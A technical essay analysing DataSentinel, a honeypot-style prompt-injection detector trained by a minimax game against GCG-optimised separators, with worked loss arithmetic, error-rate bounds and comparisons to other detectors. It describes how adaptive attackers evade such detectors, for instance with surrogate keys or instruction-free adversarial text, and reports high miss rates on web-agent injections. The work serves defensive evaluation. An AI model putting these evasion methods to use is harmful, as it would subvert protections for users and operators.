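The first term is small when the detection model $g$ is likely to return the key, and the second is small when the protected model $f$ is likely to perform the injected task. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the second term counts relative to the first.

The goals can conflict because both models receive the same text after an instruction, and the attacker needs one model to abandon its instruction while the other follows its own. A more forceful injection makes both models more likely to abandon their instructions. Suppose a token swap lowers the injection loss by 0.6 but raises the key loss by 0.9. An attack that ignores the detector would accept the swap. With $\alpha = 1$, the combined loss rises by 0.3, and the swap helps only if $\alpha$ exceeds 1.5. If $\alpha$ is too high, the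 algorithm produces injections that work but trigger the alarm, while a value that is too low produces text that passes the detector but has no effect.

The second model would also double the number of evaluations in a default GCG run, from 256,000 to 512,000, because each candidate has to go through both models. Zou and colleagues point out that gradients from several models are easy to add up when the models divide text into the same tokens. Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B, the default pair in the DataSentinel tests, have different vocabularies, which complicates this step.

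Still, the same injection can meet both goals because the instructions before it differ. It can fail after the decoy instruction and work after the target instruction, as often happened with grammar correction in the 2023 benchmark. An adaptive attacker looks for text that does this reliably.

### Why fixed test sets mislead

A template or a standard GCG string is designed for only the first of these goals, redirecting the protected model. It is not designed to make the honeypot return the key, so it gets past a honeypot only by chance. The FNR on a fixed collection of such attacks measures how often this happens.

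An average FNR can also hide a template that the detector always misses. If a detector always catches nine templates and always misses a tenth, its FNR on an equal mix of the ten is 10%, but an attacker who discovers the tenth can use only that one and get past the detector every time. The 2023 benchmark showed a similar but less extreme pattern with grammar correction as the target task, where fake completion got past known-answer detection far more often than the combined attack did.

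Nasr and colleagues criticise evaluations of defences that reuse attack prompts from earlier work or run a generic algorithm such as GCG on a small budget without adapting it to the defence. They attacked 12 defences with methods fitted to each one and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. In a 2026 study of how a model's activations respond to injections, Wang and colleagues still drew their attack samples from context ignoring, fake completion, the combined template and GCG.

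Adding the detector to GCG's loss makes the test adaptive but not necessarily strong. Nasr and colleagues say that current gradient-based attacks are unreliable, because small changes in wording can alter a model's behaviour unpredictably, and that skilled people routinely do better. They also argue that a defence should not count as secure if a GPU cluster can break it in a day. Even an adaptive test therefore gives only a lower bound on the miss rate a determined attacker could achieve.

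## Training the detector as a game: the minimax objective

Old attacks poorly predict what an attacker will do after studying the detector. DataSentinel, which Liu and colleagues presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2025, simulates such an attacker during training. One algorithm searches for injections that get past the detection model, another adjusts the model to catch them, and the two take turns. Training changes only the detection model's parameters, not the honeypot test.

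### Making the detection model easier to redirect

Developers usually train models to resist injected instructions, and that resistance made the StruQ and SecAlign models poor detectors. Liu and colleagues instead train their detection model to be more susceptible to injected instructions, because a model that abandons the decoy task more readily should miss fewer injections.

The same weakness would be dangerous in the protected model, but it does little harm in the detection model, a decoy with no tools to misuse. The defender discards the decoy's output after searching it for the key. If a contaminated email contains an instruction to forward private messages, the detection model can only produce text that nobody acts on.

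The training has to make the model more likely to output the key after clean data and less likely to after contaminated data. Weakness alone isn't enough, because a model that abandoned the decoy task after any text would flag every clean document.

### A loss for the secret key

The objective uses these symbols:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $g$ | The detection model, whose parameters the training changes |
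| $f$ | The protected model, whose parameters stay fixed |
| $s_d$ | The decoy instruction, which contains the key |
| $k$ | The secret key, a sequence of tokens $k_1$ to $k_m$ |
| $s_t$, $x_t$ | The target instruction and the clean target data |
| $s_e$, $x_e$, $y_e$ | The injected instruction, its data and the output the attacker wants |
| $z$ | The separator, which the simulated attacker optimises |
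| $x_c$ | The contaminated data: $x_t$, $z$, $s_e$ and $x_e$, in that order |
| $\ell$ | The cross-entropy loss |
| $\alpha$ | The weight of the injected task in the attacker's objective |
| $\beta$ | The weight that balances the detector's two terms |

The cross-entropy loss is the same negative logarithm that GCG lowers. For the key, after some text $x$, it is

$$\ell\big(k,\,g(s_d||x)\big) = -\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log p_g\big(k_i \mid s_d||x,\;k_1,\dots,k_{i-1}\big)$$

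where $p_g$ is the probability that the detection model gives to the next token.

Liu and colleagues say the key is seven characters long but don't state the number of tokens. Suppose each character is one token. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.9, the loss is $-7\log 0.9$, or 0.74, and the model would produce the whole key 48% of the time if it sampled its tokens. With a probability of 0.1 per token, the loss is 16.1 and the chance of producing the whole key is one in ten million.

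### What the simulated attacker maximises

The simulated attacker has the same two goals as any adaptive attacker facing a honeypot, to bring back the key and to get the injected task done, but it can change only the separator:

$$\max_{z}\;\Big[-\ell\big(k,\,g(s_d||x_c)\big)\;-\;\alpha\,\ell\big(y_e,\,f(s_t||x_c)\big)\Big]$$

The expression is largest when both losses are small. By default $\alpha$ is 1, so the two losses count equally.

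The term with the protected model $f$ favours injections that work by penalising separators that make the injection fail. Without the injected task in the objective, the attacker could evade detection with a separator that made both models treat the injected prompt as part of the article. The detection model would then return the key, because no instruction would compete with the decoy, and further training would teach it to flag harmless text.

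It also makes training more demanding. The attacker searches with GCG, which needs access to a model's parameters, so whoever trains the detector needs an open model as $f$, even if the application runs on a closed commercial one.

### What the detector minimises

The detection model should return the key after clean data, which means a small loss, and withhold it after contaminated data, which means a large one. Because training minimises the objective, the loss on contaminated data enters with a minus sign. With the weight $\beta$ on that term, the detector's problem is

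$$\min_{g}\;\Big[\ell\big(k,\,g(s_d||x_t)\big)\;-\;\beta\,\ell\big(k,\,g(s_d||x_c)\big)\Big]$$

The clean term works against false alarms and the contaminated term against misses. The default for $\beta$ is also 1, and at that value a single expression can hold both sides of the game:

$$\min_{g}\,\max_{z}\;\sum\Big[\ell\big(k,\,g(s_d||x_t)\big)-\ell\big(k,\,g(s_d||x_c)\big)-\alpha\,\ell\big(y_e,\,f(s_t||x_c)\big)\Big]$$

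The sum runs over the training tasks. The clean term doesn't contain $z$, so it doesn't affect the attacker's choice, and the term with $f$ doesn't contain $g$, so it doesn't affect the detector's. The two sides compete only over the key loss on contaminated data, which the attacker tries to lower and the detector is trained to raise.

The order of "min" and "max" matters because the attacker chooses after seeing the detection model, so the defender has to pick the model whose worst case is least bad. For example, if attacks use one of two separators, detector A might miss none of the attacks with the first and 20% of those with the second, while detector B misses 12% with either. Ordinary training on an equal mix of these attacks would favour A, because its average miss rate is only 10%. A minimax objective favours B, because an attacker who can choose the separator would raise A's miss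 rate to 20%.

### The training procedure

Liu and colleagues describe the method in three algorithms: an outer loop, the attacker's search and the detector's update. Together they run as follows:

1. Start with Mistral-7B as the detection model.
2. Sample an injected task to go with the target data.
3. Run GCG for 10 steps to find one separator that serves for all the target data. The detection model stays fixed during the search.
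4. Build the contaminated data by adding the separator and the injected prompt to the clean texts.
5. Update the detection model by gradient descent for 500 steps, using both the clean and the contaminated data. The separator now stays fixed.
6. Return to step 2 with the updated model, until three rounds are complete.

In one line of the published pseudocode, the symbol for the set of target tasks must be a mistake for the symbol for the set of injected tasks.

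The training data are 500 summarisation tasks from Gigaword, a collection of news sentences paired with headlines. Liu and colleagues test the detection model on summarisation and six other kinds of task that are not in the training data.

Training uses QLoRA to save memory. QLoRA keeps the original parameters fixed at low precision and learns small corrections to them. Each correction is the product of two narrow matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a correction of rank 4 has 32,768 adjustable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix itself. Training takes about three hours on one GPU.

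Training takes so few resources that a defender can repeat it whenever a new attack appears. However, over three rounds, the detection model gets 1,500 updates while the attacker gets only 30 GCG steps.

### One round with numbers

This example covers one round with the earlier seven-token key and both weights at 1. The probabilities below are invented, but the losses follow from them.

| Stage | Probability per key token, clean | Probability per key token, contaminated | Clean loss | Contaminated loss | Detector's objective |
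|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attacker's search | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 4.85 | −4.11 |
| After the attacker's search | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.00 |
| After the detector's update | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.74 | 16.12 | −15.38 |

The attacker begins with a separator that gives an uncertain detection result. GCG swaps tokens until the detection model is as likely to output the key after contaminated data as after clean data. Suppose these swaps also make the injection slightly less effective, raising the loss on the injected task from 1.20 to 1.50. The attacker's combined loss still falls from 6.05 to 2.24, so GCG keeps the swaps.

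At this point the detector's objective is zero, because the model responds the same way to both kinds of data. The 500 updates then lower the probability on contaminated data to 0.1 per token, while the probability on clean data stays at 0.9, so the objective falls to −15.38. In the next round, the attacker looks for a separator that makes the updated model output the key again.

The objective can fall sharply even if the detector gets worse on clean documents. If the update had also cut the probability on clean data to 0.5 per token, the clean loss would have been 4.85 and the objective −11.27, still far below zero. A model that sampled its output from these probabilities would then return the complete key after fewer than 1% of clean documents. Further updates could fix this, since −15.38 is lower than −11.27, but the false alarm rate can't be read from the objective's value, so the defender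 has to measure it separately on clean documents.

### One separator for every document

Sharing a separator reduces the computation needed for training, since tailoring one to each of 500 tasks would take 500 searches per round instead of one. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the shared separator may make the simulated attacker weaker than a real one.

The weakness follows from the arithmetic of maxima. If $A_i(z)$ is the attacker's score on task $i$ with separator $z$, then

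$$\max_{z}\sum_i A_i(z)\;\le\;\sum_i \max_{z_i} A_i(z_i)$$

Suppose the training data consist of one article about football and one about banks. Separator P lowers the key loss to 0.5 on the football article but leaves it at 6 on the bank article, Q does the reverse, and R gives 2 on both. The shared search selects R because its total loss is 4, compared with 6.5 for P or Q. An attacker contaminating only the football article would choose P and reach a loss of 0.5. The detection model has trained against R, but its training may never have included P.

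Training against a shared separator could carry over to new documents better than training against separators tailored to each article. Text that works on hundreds of articles probably exploits a general weakness of the detection model, while tailored text may exploit a quirk of one article. A shared separator also resembles what attackers do when they reuse a template.

The search is also narrow because it changes the separator but not the injected instruction, whereas a real attacker can rewrite every word they place in a document. Choudhary and colleagues later got past the trained detector with an injection that put the trick in the instruction.

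The simulated attacker is stronger than a real one in one respect, because it knows the key. Its objective contains $k$, so GCG can search for tokens that make the exact letters of the key more likely.

An attacker that knows more isn't necessarily better to train against. GCG might put pieces of the key into the separator because they make the attack more effective, which an outsider could do only by luck. Rounds spent on such separators would train the detection model to withstand an attack it will not face. It is hard to tell whether this happened without looking at the separators, but ten steps give GCG little opportunity to do this.

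The training also uses a single fixed key, so a defender who draws a new key for every document relies on the model to treat unfamiliar keys the same way as the one it was trained on. Choudhary and colleagues tried 500 random keys of the same length on the trained model, and it could copy most of them, though their experiment concerned attacks and not clean documents.

### Ten inner steps, or more than a hundred

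Liu and colleagues also report ablations, experiments that change one part of a method to see how much it matters, but these leave it unclear how long the attacker's search should run. They recommend more than 100 inner steps for the search but use 10 by default. One number may be a misprint. If both are correct, the standard detector was trained with less than a tenth of the recommended steps.

Ten steps are also far fewer than NeuralExec or the original GCG experiments used. If a detector trained this way does well in tests, a strong opponent during training is probably not the reason. Fine-tuning on clean and contaminated examples may account for most of its performance. Liu and colleagues also trained a variant without the attacker, which allows a more direct check of this explanation.

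The ablation also describes the effect of $\beta$ as the opposite of what the detector's objective implies. Putting more weight on the contaminated term should reduce misses but increase false alarms, so a defender tuning this balance should rely on the formula and then measure both rates.

Comparing trained and untrained models gives a better idea of what fine-tuning changes. In tests by Liu and colleagues, fine-tuning cut Mistral-7B's false alarms on 700 clean inputs from 52 to one. Choudhary and colleagues found a far larger change. Their untrained Mistral-7B flagged 79% to 100% of clean inputs, depending on the task, while the trained detector flagged 0% or 1%.

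The two starting points can't both describe the same model under the same conditions. Choudhary and colleagues link to the original release of Mistral-7B, which its developer had not yet trained to follow instructions. Such a model may continue the text instead of repeating the key, which would explain the false alarms. If Liu and colleagues used an instruction-trained version as their baseline, it would have repeated the key much more reliably.

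Choudhary and colleagues also report that their untrained model missed only 0.8% to 8.5% of combined attacks, and they describe the fine-tuned detector's 0% miss rate as a marginal improvement. But a model that flags nearly every clean document will also flag nearly every contaminated one, whether or not it reacts to the injection. By their figures, the main benefit of fine-tuning was that the model learned to return the key when the document is clean.

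### Withholding the key and obeying the injection

DataSentinel's training objective doesn't reward the detection model for obeying injected instructions, because it contains no term for how well that model performs the injected task. The desired output $y_e$ appears only in the attacker's objective, where it concerns the protected model. Even so, people often describe the training as teaching the detection model to obey injected instructions, and Choudhary and colleagues write that it trains the model to prefer them over the decoy.

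Choudhary and colleagues separate two requirements for a detection model that receives contaminated data. It should fail to return the key, and it should carry out the injected instruction. The loss directly encourages only the first. Suppose an injection asks for a summary of a news sentence. The detection model could summarize the sentence, refuse to answer, print nonsense or warn the reader about an attack. All of these responses have the same loss if they make the key equally unlikely.

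The training could therefore produce quite different detectors:

- The model may obey any instruction in the document, and lose the key as a side effect.
- The model may recognise signs of an injection, such as a sudden request after a news sentence, and then produce anything except the key. It would be a classifier that reports its verdict by leaving out a string.
- The model may react to something that merely accompanies the injections in the training data, such as odd tokens in the separator or the presence of two articles instead of one.

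Obedience seems the easiest to learn, because a language model already has some tendency to follow the most recent instruction, and small corrections can strengthen it. In the film review example, the trained model followed the injected instruction and answered "negative". But one example can't show how the model behaves in general, and a single model could combine all three habits.

The difference matters when an attacker writes an instruction whose correct execution produces the key. A model that obeys would return the key and let the document pass, while one that recognises injections might still withhold it. Choudhary and colleagues argue that fine-tuning reinforces both obedience and neglect of the decoy. That claim is about what the model learns, so it needs experiments and can't be derived from the formula.

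The clean term uses news sentences, which seldom contain a request that a language model could carry out, so a training example that contains an instruction is nearly always contaminated. Training therefore does little to teach the model to return the key when a document contains a harmless instruction, such as a worksheet exercise. Adding worksheets and manuals to the clean data would help, but it would also teach the model to ignore some instructions, and an attacker could imitate the style of those documents.

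The loss also differs from the defender's final test. The test checks whether the key appears anywhere in the output, while the loss measures the probability that the output begins with it. If the model writes a summary of a contaminated document and then adds the key, the contaminated loss can be large, which counts as a success under the objective. The test would still find the key and classify the document as clean.

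Conversely, the loss can keep rising after the verdict is settled. One wrong letter is enough for the test to flag a document. Suppose the probability of the first key token falls from 0.9 to 0.1 on contaminated data while the other six stay at 0.9. A model that always chooses the most likely token would no longer start with the right letter, yet the loss rises only from 0.74 to 2.93. Lowering the other six to 0.1 adds another 13.2, but those probabilities apply only if the model has already printed the beginning of the key, which now rarely happens. Much of the apparent progress can therefore come from changes that don't affect the verdict.

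### An objective without a floor

The contaminated term has no lower bound. If the probability per key token drops from 0.1 to 0.01, the chance of the whole key drops from one in ten million to one in a hundred trillion. This has no practical value for the defender, but it lowers the detector's objective by a further 16.1, more than the entire drop from 0.9 to 0.1 did. No model reaches a minimum, because a lower probability always gives a better score, so training ends only when it runs out of steps.

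The clean term cannot fall below zero, and its gradient shrinks as it approaches zero. For a single token, the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's raw score for the correct token is $p - 1$, where $p$ is the token's probability. On clean data with $p = 0.9$, the size of this gradient is 0.1. On contaminated data, it is 0.9 at $p = 0.1$ and 0.99 at $p = 0.01$. The contaminated term therefore produces its largest gradients after the model has already learned not to output the key. If clean performance worsens, the clean term's gradient grows again, which gives some protection against further decline.

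Researchers know this problem from machine unlearning, which tries to make a model forget part of its training data. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) describes gradient ascent, which raises the loss on unwanted answers, as the simplest way to push a model away from them. Unlearning methods often add ordinary training on data the model should retain. DataSentinel's update has the same form as this combination, with clean documents in place of the retained data.

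Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, tested gradient ascent alone on a model that had learned biographies of fictitious authors. The model's general usefulness quickly dropped to zero, and its output turned to gibberish. They attribute the collapse to a gradient that stays about the same size after the model has stopped giving the unwanted answer.

Retained data reduce the problem but may not remove it. Garg, Saratchandran and colleagues (2025) proved in *Stable Forgetting* that, for a simple type of network, if gradient ascent without retained data drives the loss to infinity, the raw scores grow without limit, and so do either the last layer's weights or their gradients. In experiments on language models, they also saw weights grow excessively when they combined ascent with training on retained data and used LoRA, which QLoRA builds on.

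None of these experiments involved a honeypot, and DataSentinel differs from them in two ways that reduce the danger. Its training is short, at 1,500 updates, and gibberish is a good response to contaminated data because it doesn't contain the key. A collapse would matter only if it spread to clean documents, and the test data show no sign of that, with one false alarm in 700. Long or unusual clean documents would be a harder test.

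A loss with a floor is available. Zhang and colleagues replace gradient ascent with an expression that, in one setting, is

$$2\log\left(1+\frac{p}{p_0}\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability of the whole unwanted answer under the current model and $p_0$ its probability under the starting model. Applied to the key in the worked round, this loss would begin at 1.39, when $p$ equals $p_0$. At a probability of 0.1 per token it would be below one millionth, and a further drop to 0.01 would change almost nothing. The updates would then concentrate on attacks that still bring the key back and on clean documents that lose it.

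### Taking turns is not solving the game

Solving the minimax problem exactly would require finding the best separator against every version of the detection model considered during training. The procedure instead finds one fairly good separator, keeps it fixed for 500 model updates, and then looks for another. Because the separators are strings of discrete tokens and the detection model is a large neural network, the guarantees that exist for simpler minimax problems don't apply. Training ends after the third round of updates, without a search for a new separator against the final model.

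During those 500 updates, the detection model trains against an attack on an earlier version of itself. A separator may stop working after the first few dozen updates. The remaining updates then make the model more confident about an attack it already catches, and the objective can keep falling because it has no lower bound.

In experiments with AI agents, a fixed set of attacks quickly stopped being useful. *CoDeL* (2026) describes a method that trains an attacker and an agent in turns so that the agent learns to resist injections. When the attacks were fixed, their success rate fell from 0.404 to 0.045 within three rounds and reached zero over the next six. When both sides kept learning, the rate fell more slowly and less steadily, from 0.294 to 0.032 over ten rounds, because each round exposed new weaknesses. When only the attacker learned, the rate rose from 0.273 to 0.662.

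The agent trained on fixed attacks only had to handle attacks it had already seen, while the other faced an opponent that kept improving, so the faster fall doesn't mean that fixed attacks produced the better defence. Rounds in *CoDeL* and DataSentinel aren't directly comparable, and *CoDeL* trains an agent to resist attacks while DataSentinel trains a detection model to give in to them. Still, the results support changing the attack more often over training longer against each one. Within DataSentinel's budget of 1,500 updates, 30 rounds of 50 would expose the detection model to ten times as many separators but require ten times as many searches.

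A model can also lose the ability to catch earlier attacks. In each round, DataSentinel builds its contaminated data with only the latest separator, so the objective no longer penalises misses on previous ones. An attacker could then succeed by reusing an earlier attack. *CoER* (2026) trains its attacker and defender against past opponents as well as current ones, and later uses retained attackers to find remaining weaknesses. DataSentinel could similarly mix the separators from all earlier rounds into its contaminated data, which would need no additional searches.

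## The false negative rates DataSentinel's authors measured

DataSentinel's simulated attacker gets only thirty search steps in all of training, which seems few to prepare a detector for a determined opponent. Liu and colleagues tested the trained model first on nine attacks from earlier work, none of which takes the honeypot into account, and then on three of their own that do.

### Nine known attacks

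The tests use the seven tasks of the 2023 benchmark, each as both target and injected task, with 100 contaminated inputs per combination. The total for the nine attacks is 35,700 inputs, fewer than the 44,100 needed to test every attack on all 49 combinations. This total is consistent with seven attacks tested on every combination and two tested with only 100 inputs per target task. PLeak is presumably one of the two, since it is designed to extract the application's own instruction and has no injected task to vary.

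DataSentinel's false positive rate was 0.00 or 0.01, depending on the target task. The paper's text gives a false negative rate of at most 0.07, but the highest value in its detailed results is 0.02. The paper also tests six other detectors. One of them, known-answer detection with an untrained model, raised false alarms on 1% to 10% of clean inputs and missed up to 21% of inputs contaminated with NeuralExec. Fine-tuning therefore reduced both kinds of error. However, even the untrained model caught at least 79% of the NeuralExec inputs, so the known attacks are of limited use for distinguishing a good detector from a mediocre one.

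Prompt Guard, also among the six, had an FPR of 0.60 to 1.00 in these tests, higher than in *Passing the Test You Trained On*. There, its first version flagged 5.8% of ordinary emails, web pages and software documentation. It also flagged 32% of clean tool outputs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office, travel and banking tasks, and 5% of those from τ-bench, which simulates customer service. Prompt Guard 2 flagged at most 0.6% of each.

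The newer version, Prompt Guard 2, is also harder to beat. With the threshold set for 1% false alarms, its larger model caught 69% of the injections on AgentDojo and 58% on τ-bench, but only 10% on BIPIA, a collection of contaminated emails, tables and programming answers. *Passing the Test You Trained On* tested fifteen detectors but not DataSentinel, so these figures don't show whether DataSentinel or Prompt Guard 2 is better. They do make beating the Prompt Guard results in the 2025 paper look less impressive.

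### What zero misses can establish

Many of DataSentinel's miss rates are zero or close to it, and each rests on a limited number of inputs. If the true miss rate is $p$ and the inputs are independent, the chance of seeing no misses in $n$ inputs is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that would still produce this result 5% of the time is the upper 95% bound:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

One combination of target and injected task has 100 inputs per attack. Pooling the seven target tasks gives 700 for each injected task.

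| Inputs tested, none missed | Upper 95% bound on the FNR | Attempts for an even chance of at least one miss at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | about 23 |
| 700 | 0.43% | about 162 |

Even if a detector scores perfectly on 100 inputs, an attacker might still expect to get past it within a few dozen varied attempts. For someone who can publish hundreds of web pages, even the lower bound is high enough to exploit. These are the worst rates the data allow, and the true ones may be far lower.

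The measured FPR of one in 700 is consistent with a true FPR of up to about 0.7%. If one document in 1,000 is contaminated and the FNR is 10%, as in the earlier example, 39% of alarms would be real at the measured FPR and 12% at the upper bound.

Independence is a generous assumption for the optimised attacks. The Universal attack, for example, reuses one separator across many documents. A hundred documents with the same separator give a good estimate of how that separator performs, but they test only one separator. The bound also applies only to the attacks in the test, and adding more inputs built from known methods would not bound the miss rate against an untried method.

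### Protected models outside the training

Liu and colleagues tested DataSentinel with protected models that weren't used to train it, and report that it remained effective. This matters for companies that run closed commercial models, because they have to train the detector with an open model instead.

For hand-written attacks, this result follows from the design. The honeypot test never calls the protected model, and the detection model receives the same contaminated text whichever model is protected, so the miss rate on a fixed template cannot depend on that model. Only the optimised attacks test whether detection transfers across protected models, because their algorithms tune the text to a particular model and produce different tokens for a different one.

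Replacing the protected model therefore doesn't alone require retraining the detector, but the defender does need to measure the ASV again, because the new model may follow more or fewer of the injections the detector misses.

### An attack that does not know the key

In the three adaptive attacks, the attacker knows how the honeypot works. Two are hand-written injections worded to account for the decoy instruction. In the third, the attacker uses GCG with full access to both models and lacks only the secret key.

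This is an obstacle because GCG needs a definite output to aim for. Liu and colleagues get round it with surrogate keys, random strings that the attacker draws and puts into the decoy template in place of the real one. With $n$ surrogate keys $k_1$ to $k_n$, the attacker's problem amounts to

$$\min_{x_c}\;\Big[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\ell\big(k_j,\,g(s_d(k_j)||x_c)\big)\;+\;\alpha\,\ell\big(y_e,\,f(s_t||x_c)\big)\Big]$$

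The first part is the average loss on returning whichever key the decoy instruction contains. The second is the same as in the version with a known key.

Averaging the loss over surrogate keys steers the search away from token swaps that help with only one key. Suppose there are two surrogate keys. One swap puts a fragment of the first key into the document, which lowers that key's loss by 3 and leaves the other's unchanged. A different swap makes the detection model more likely to follow the decoy instruction and lowers both losses by 2. The first swap lowers the average loss by 1.5 and the second by 2, so GCG ranks the second higher, and the second is also the one likely to work with a key the attacker has never seen. Averaging takes more computation because every candidate has to go through the detection model once for each surrogate key.

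Liu and colleagues ran this attack, with sentiment analysis as the injected task, against three detectors: plain known-answer detection; a version labelled Min in the paper, which had the detector's half of the minimax training but no simulated attacker; and DataSentinel.

| Detector | FNR under the optimised adaptive attack |
|---|---|
| Plain known-answer detection | 0.18 to 0.93 |
| Fine-tuned without a simulated attacker (Min) | 0.16 to 0.96 |
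| DataSentinel (Minimax) | 0.00 to 0.06, with one exception at 0.87 |

Plain known-answer detection missed at most 21% of NeuralExec inputs, but up to 93% of inputs when the attack took the detector into account. Its good results against known attacks therefore depended heavily on the attackers not knowing about it.

Against an adaptive attack, the Min variant, which was only fine-tuned on contaminated examples, did no better than the untrained model. Adding three short searches by a simulated attacker to the training cut the false negative rate to a few per cent in all but one case. Most of DataSentinel's protection against adaptive attacks therefore seems to come from the simulated attacker, even though it is so weak that ordinary fine-tuning had looked like the more probable source.

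It is less clear what the detection model learned from the simulated attacker. That attacker also uses GCG, so the model had already been trained on the strings of odd tokens GCG tends to produce. It could have learned to withhold the key whenever such tokens appear, which would be useless against an injection written in ordinary prose. The exception in the table is some evidence against this, because GCG edited the text there too and the model still returned the key 87% of the time. But an attack that succeeds so easily may have needed fewer odd tokens, so the exception doesn't settle the question.

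Liu and colleagues do not state how many inputs they used to measure each of these rates under adaptive attacks. If they used 100, as in the other tests, an FNR of 0.06 would be compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 13%. That uncertainty is small compared with the gap between DataSentinel's rates and the upper end of the other two ranges.

### Attacks without an instruction

The exception was when the target task was also sentiment analysis. The application classified text as positive or negative, and the attacker wanted one of those two answers.

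In an application that checks messages for hate speech, by contrast, no ordinary message will produce the output "negative", which is a label from a different task. An attacker who wants that output needs an instruction that redirects the model, and this instruction also disturbs the decoy task. When the application classifies sentiment, "negative" is already a valid answer, so the attacker only has to make a favourable review look unfavourable to the model. GCG may change any token in the contaminated input, so it can replace the injected instruction with text that only misleads the model.

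The detection model then returns the key because the document contains no instruction that competes with the decoy, so in a narrow sense the verdict is correct. Liu and colleagues concede that their detector is less effective against this kind of adversarial example. More rounds of the same training would probably not help much, since the honeypot responds to instructions and the document may not contain any.

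An attacker may want the model to give a particular valid answer to its target task. For example, a spammer wants a spam filter to answer "not spam", and a job applicant wants a screening model to recommend an interview. An injected instruction may be the easiest way to get that answer, but there are others, and a detector that catches instructions gives the attacker a reason to look for them.

*WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected 991 pieces of text from published attacks on web agents, which are models that browse and click on a user's behalf. Its authors include two of DataSentinel's, and they used the publicly released version of the detector. In 390 of the pieces, at least one of two human annotators found no explicit instruction. These were 204 captions that a model wrote for manipulated product images and 186 page elements meant to make an agent enter personal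 details. DataSentinel caught none of the 390. Prompt Guard 2 caught 17 of the captions, and the other individual text detectors caught none of these pieces.

*WAInjectBench* also includes a small adaptive test of PromptArmor, a detector that asks GPT-4o whether a text contains a malicious instruction. The researchers rewrote injected forum posts by hand to remove the explicit instructions while keeping their purpose, and the share that PromptArmor caught fell from 70% to 36%. (The benchmark's main results give the starting figure as 61%.) So the weakness is not limited to honeypots, although PromptArmor, which relies on a text's meaning, still caught some of the rewritten posts.

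On a strict definition, text without an instruction is not a prompt injection, so it would be unfair to say these misses show DataSentinel failing at its intended job. But that distinction doesn't help the operator of a spam filter or a shopping agent. If attackers can gain by manipulating an application's answers to its own task, the application needs a separate defence against misleading data, whatever it uses against instructions.

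### A precedent from image classifiers

Researchers had faced a similar problem with image classifiers some years earlier. An adversarial image is altered so slightly that a person may not notice, yet the classifier mislabels it. When attempts to make classifiers label such images correctly mostly failed, several groups tried to detect the images instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) attacked ten of these detectors, drawn from seven papers.

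Carlini and Wagner distinguished three attackers by what they know. The first is unaware of the detector and attacks only the classifier. The second has the detector's parameters and adds the detector to the loss function. The third knows the detection method but not the parameters, so it develops attacks against a substitute trained in the same way. When Carlini and Wagner used a strong attack algorithm, six of the ten detectors were significantly less effective against the first attacker than their inventors believed. All ten failed against attacks tailored to them.

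One of these detectors resembles the Min variant. Its inventors generated adversarial images and retrained the classifier to put them in a class of their own. On images of handwritten digits, it detected 98.5% of attacks by an opponent who didn't know about it. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the retrained model directly, they succeeded every time, with only about 10% more distortion than they needed against the original classifier. An attacker using a substitute model trained on separate data still succeeded 98% of the time. Both attacks worked because they found images unlike the ones the detector had learned to recognise.

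DataSentinel's training also generates new attacks against each updated model, so the precedent doesn't show that it must fail. The precedent is more useful as a warning that a flawed attack can make a weak detector look moderately robust. Another of the ten detectors runs the classifier repeatedly with random parts switched off and raises an alarm if the answers vary too much. Carlini and Wagner first attacked it with the type of combined loss that had beaten earlier detectors, and it still caught 60% of the images. The detector's part of the loss varied on such a different scale from the rest that no fixed weight could balance them, and gradient descent made poor progress. Carlini and Wagner then changed their approach and broke this detector as well.

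They warn that the most obvious loss function often makes a defence look much stronger than it is. The problem is worse for text, because tokens can't be adjusted smoothly as pixels can, so resistance to GCG is weaker evidence of robustness than resistance to a good attack on images.

Carlini and Wagner reason that if an attack with full access to the detector fails, one with less access will fail too, since the attacker's position is strictly harder. That holds for the best possible attack at each level of access, but not for particular algorithms, and someone with no access to the parameters may find wording that GCG would never reach. Attacks published after DataSentinel got past it at high rates.

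### How hard the adaptive test was

The optimised attack's 50 steps were enough to defeat the other two detectors in many cases, but they may not be enough against a trained model. In the worked training round, the invented losses on contaminated data were 4.85 for an untrained model and 16.12 for a trained one. If each step lowered the loss by 0.1, then after 50 steps the untrained model's loss would be close to zero and the trained model's would still be above 11. If the test stopped there, the trained model would appear to resist the attack, although the attack might only need more steps.

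This is a real possibility because DataSentinel's objective has no lower bound and so always rewards a higher loss on contaminated data. The Min variant's objective did the same and the variant still failed, so a high starting loss is at most part of the explanation. It would help to plot the miss rate against the number of search steps. If the rate stayed flat from 50 to 1,000 steps, the resistance would look genuine, at least against GCG.

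The search goal was also narrower than it had to be. The attack looks for inputs that make the detection model output exactly the key. GCG would therefore discard a candidate that produced a sentiment label followed by the key, even though that candidate would pass the honeypot test. Training used the same loss, so the attack searched for the behaviour the model had learned to avoid and ignored outputs that training had never penalised. The image detectors are a reason to distrust this loss function, even though it is the obvious choice.

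The result is also limited by the use of a single injected task, sentiment analysis. The task asks for one word, which takes little text to request and gives GCG a short target output. An instruction to write a summary or send an email might be harder to combine with returning the key, or easier to disguise as part of a document, but the adaptive rates don't show which. The conference's reviewers also had concerns about adaptive attacks, and the paper includes their comments in an appendix.

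All these tests also use short texts, such as news sentences, film reviews and phone messages, and most of the tasks end in a label. The injections that *WAInjectBench* took from attacks on web agents are written quite differently, and no one had optimised them against the detector. Even so, DataSentinel missed most of those with an explicit instruction:

| Injected text with an explicit instruction | Number | Caught by DataSentinel |
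|---|---|---|
| Page elements that ask for personal details | 62 | 98% |
| Page text from a second collection of attacks | 114 | 86% |
| Emails and messages | 31 | 39% |
| Captions of manipulated product images | 94 | 10% |
| Pop-ups | 216 | 0% |
| Forum posts and issue reports | 84 | 0% |

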